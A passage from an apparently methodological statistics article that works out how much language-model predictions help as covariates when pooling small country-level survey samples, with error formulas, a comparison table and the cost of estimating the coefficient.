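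All of these corrections need a sample in which every person had a known chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues showed what happens otherwise by sampling users' ratings of AI replies so that rejected replies were about twice as likely to appear. As the samples grew, the bias in the estimated averages stayed the same, while the intervals narrowed and missed the true averages increasingly often. Predictions don't solve this problem, because the errors measured in a skewed sample are skewed too. A survey of volunteers would have the same problem.

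### How much spread would the combination recover?

Kim measured the error of the cell estimates, not how much of the variance between cells they recovered, and did not test any countries. But the two-level model makes it possible to calculate what a covariate would do for the spread between countries. If the model's figures have a pattern correlation of r with the true means, the variance they leave unexplained is A(1 − r²). Pooling a direct estimate toward the prediction then gives

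expected squared error = A(1 − r²)D / [A(1 − r²) + D],

and the spread ratio is

k = √(1 − expected squared error/A).

The table applies this to the running example and assumes that the researcher knows the right coefficient.

| Covariate | r | k, 39 respondents | Typical error | k, no respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Like GPT-5 on everyday norms | 0.27 | 0.72 | 5.5 | 0.27 | 7.7 |
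| Like Qwen with the short profile | 0.52 | 0.76 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 6.8 |
| Like Claude Sonnet 4.6 on attitudes to AI | 0.70 | 0.81 | 4.6 | 0.70 | 5.7 |

For surveyed countries, the gain is small unless r is high. A covariate with an r of 0.27 has about the same effect as interviewing three more people per country, and one with an r of 0.52 has the effect of about 15 more. An r of 0.70 has nearly the same effect as doubling the sample. The gain is greater for countries with no respondents, where ordinary pooling can give only the grand mean. The estimated differences between those countries are still compressed, with k equal to r.

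A researcher who needs the full spread could stretch the pooled estimates afterwards, as in constrained Bayes estimation. With 39 respondents per country, the typical error would then be 5.5 points with the Qwen-like covariate and 6.1 without a covariate.

In practice, the researcher has to estimate the coefficient from the same small survey, which uses up part of the gain. For surveyed countries, the added squared error is about

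D² / {m[A(1 − r²) + D]},

where m is the number of countries. With 30 countries and an r of 0.27, this is 1.1, while the covariate lowers the squared error by only 1.2, so almost nothing is left. With an r of 0.52, the cost is 1.2 and the gain is 5.0. With only ten countries, the weaker covariate would do more harm than good, and the stronger one would lose about three quarters of its benefit.

How much a language model helps also depends on which other covariates are available. In the running example, Wang's average of neighbouring countries (r = 0.55) would give a k of 0.77, and the regression on region and national income (r = 0.62) would give 0.79, both slightly more than Qwen's 0.76. A survey that covers many countries provides such predictors at almost no extra cost. Adding the language model's figures would then help only to the extent that they contain information that region and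 income do not.
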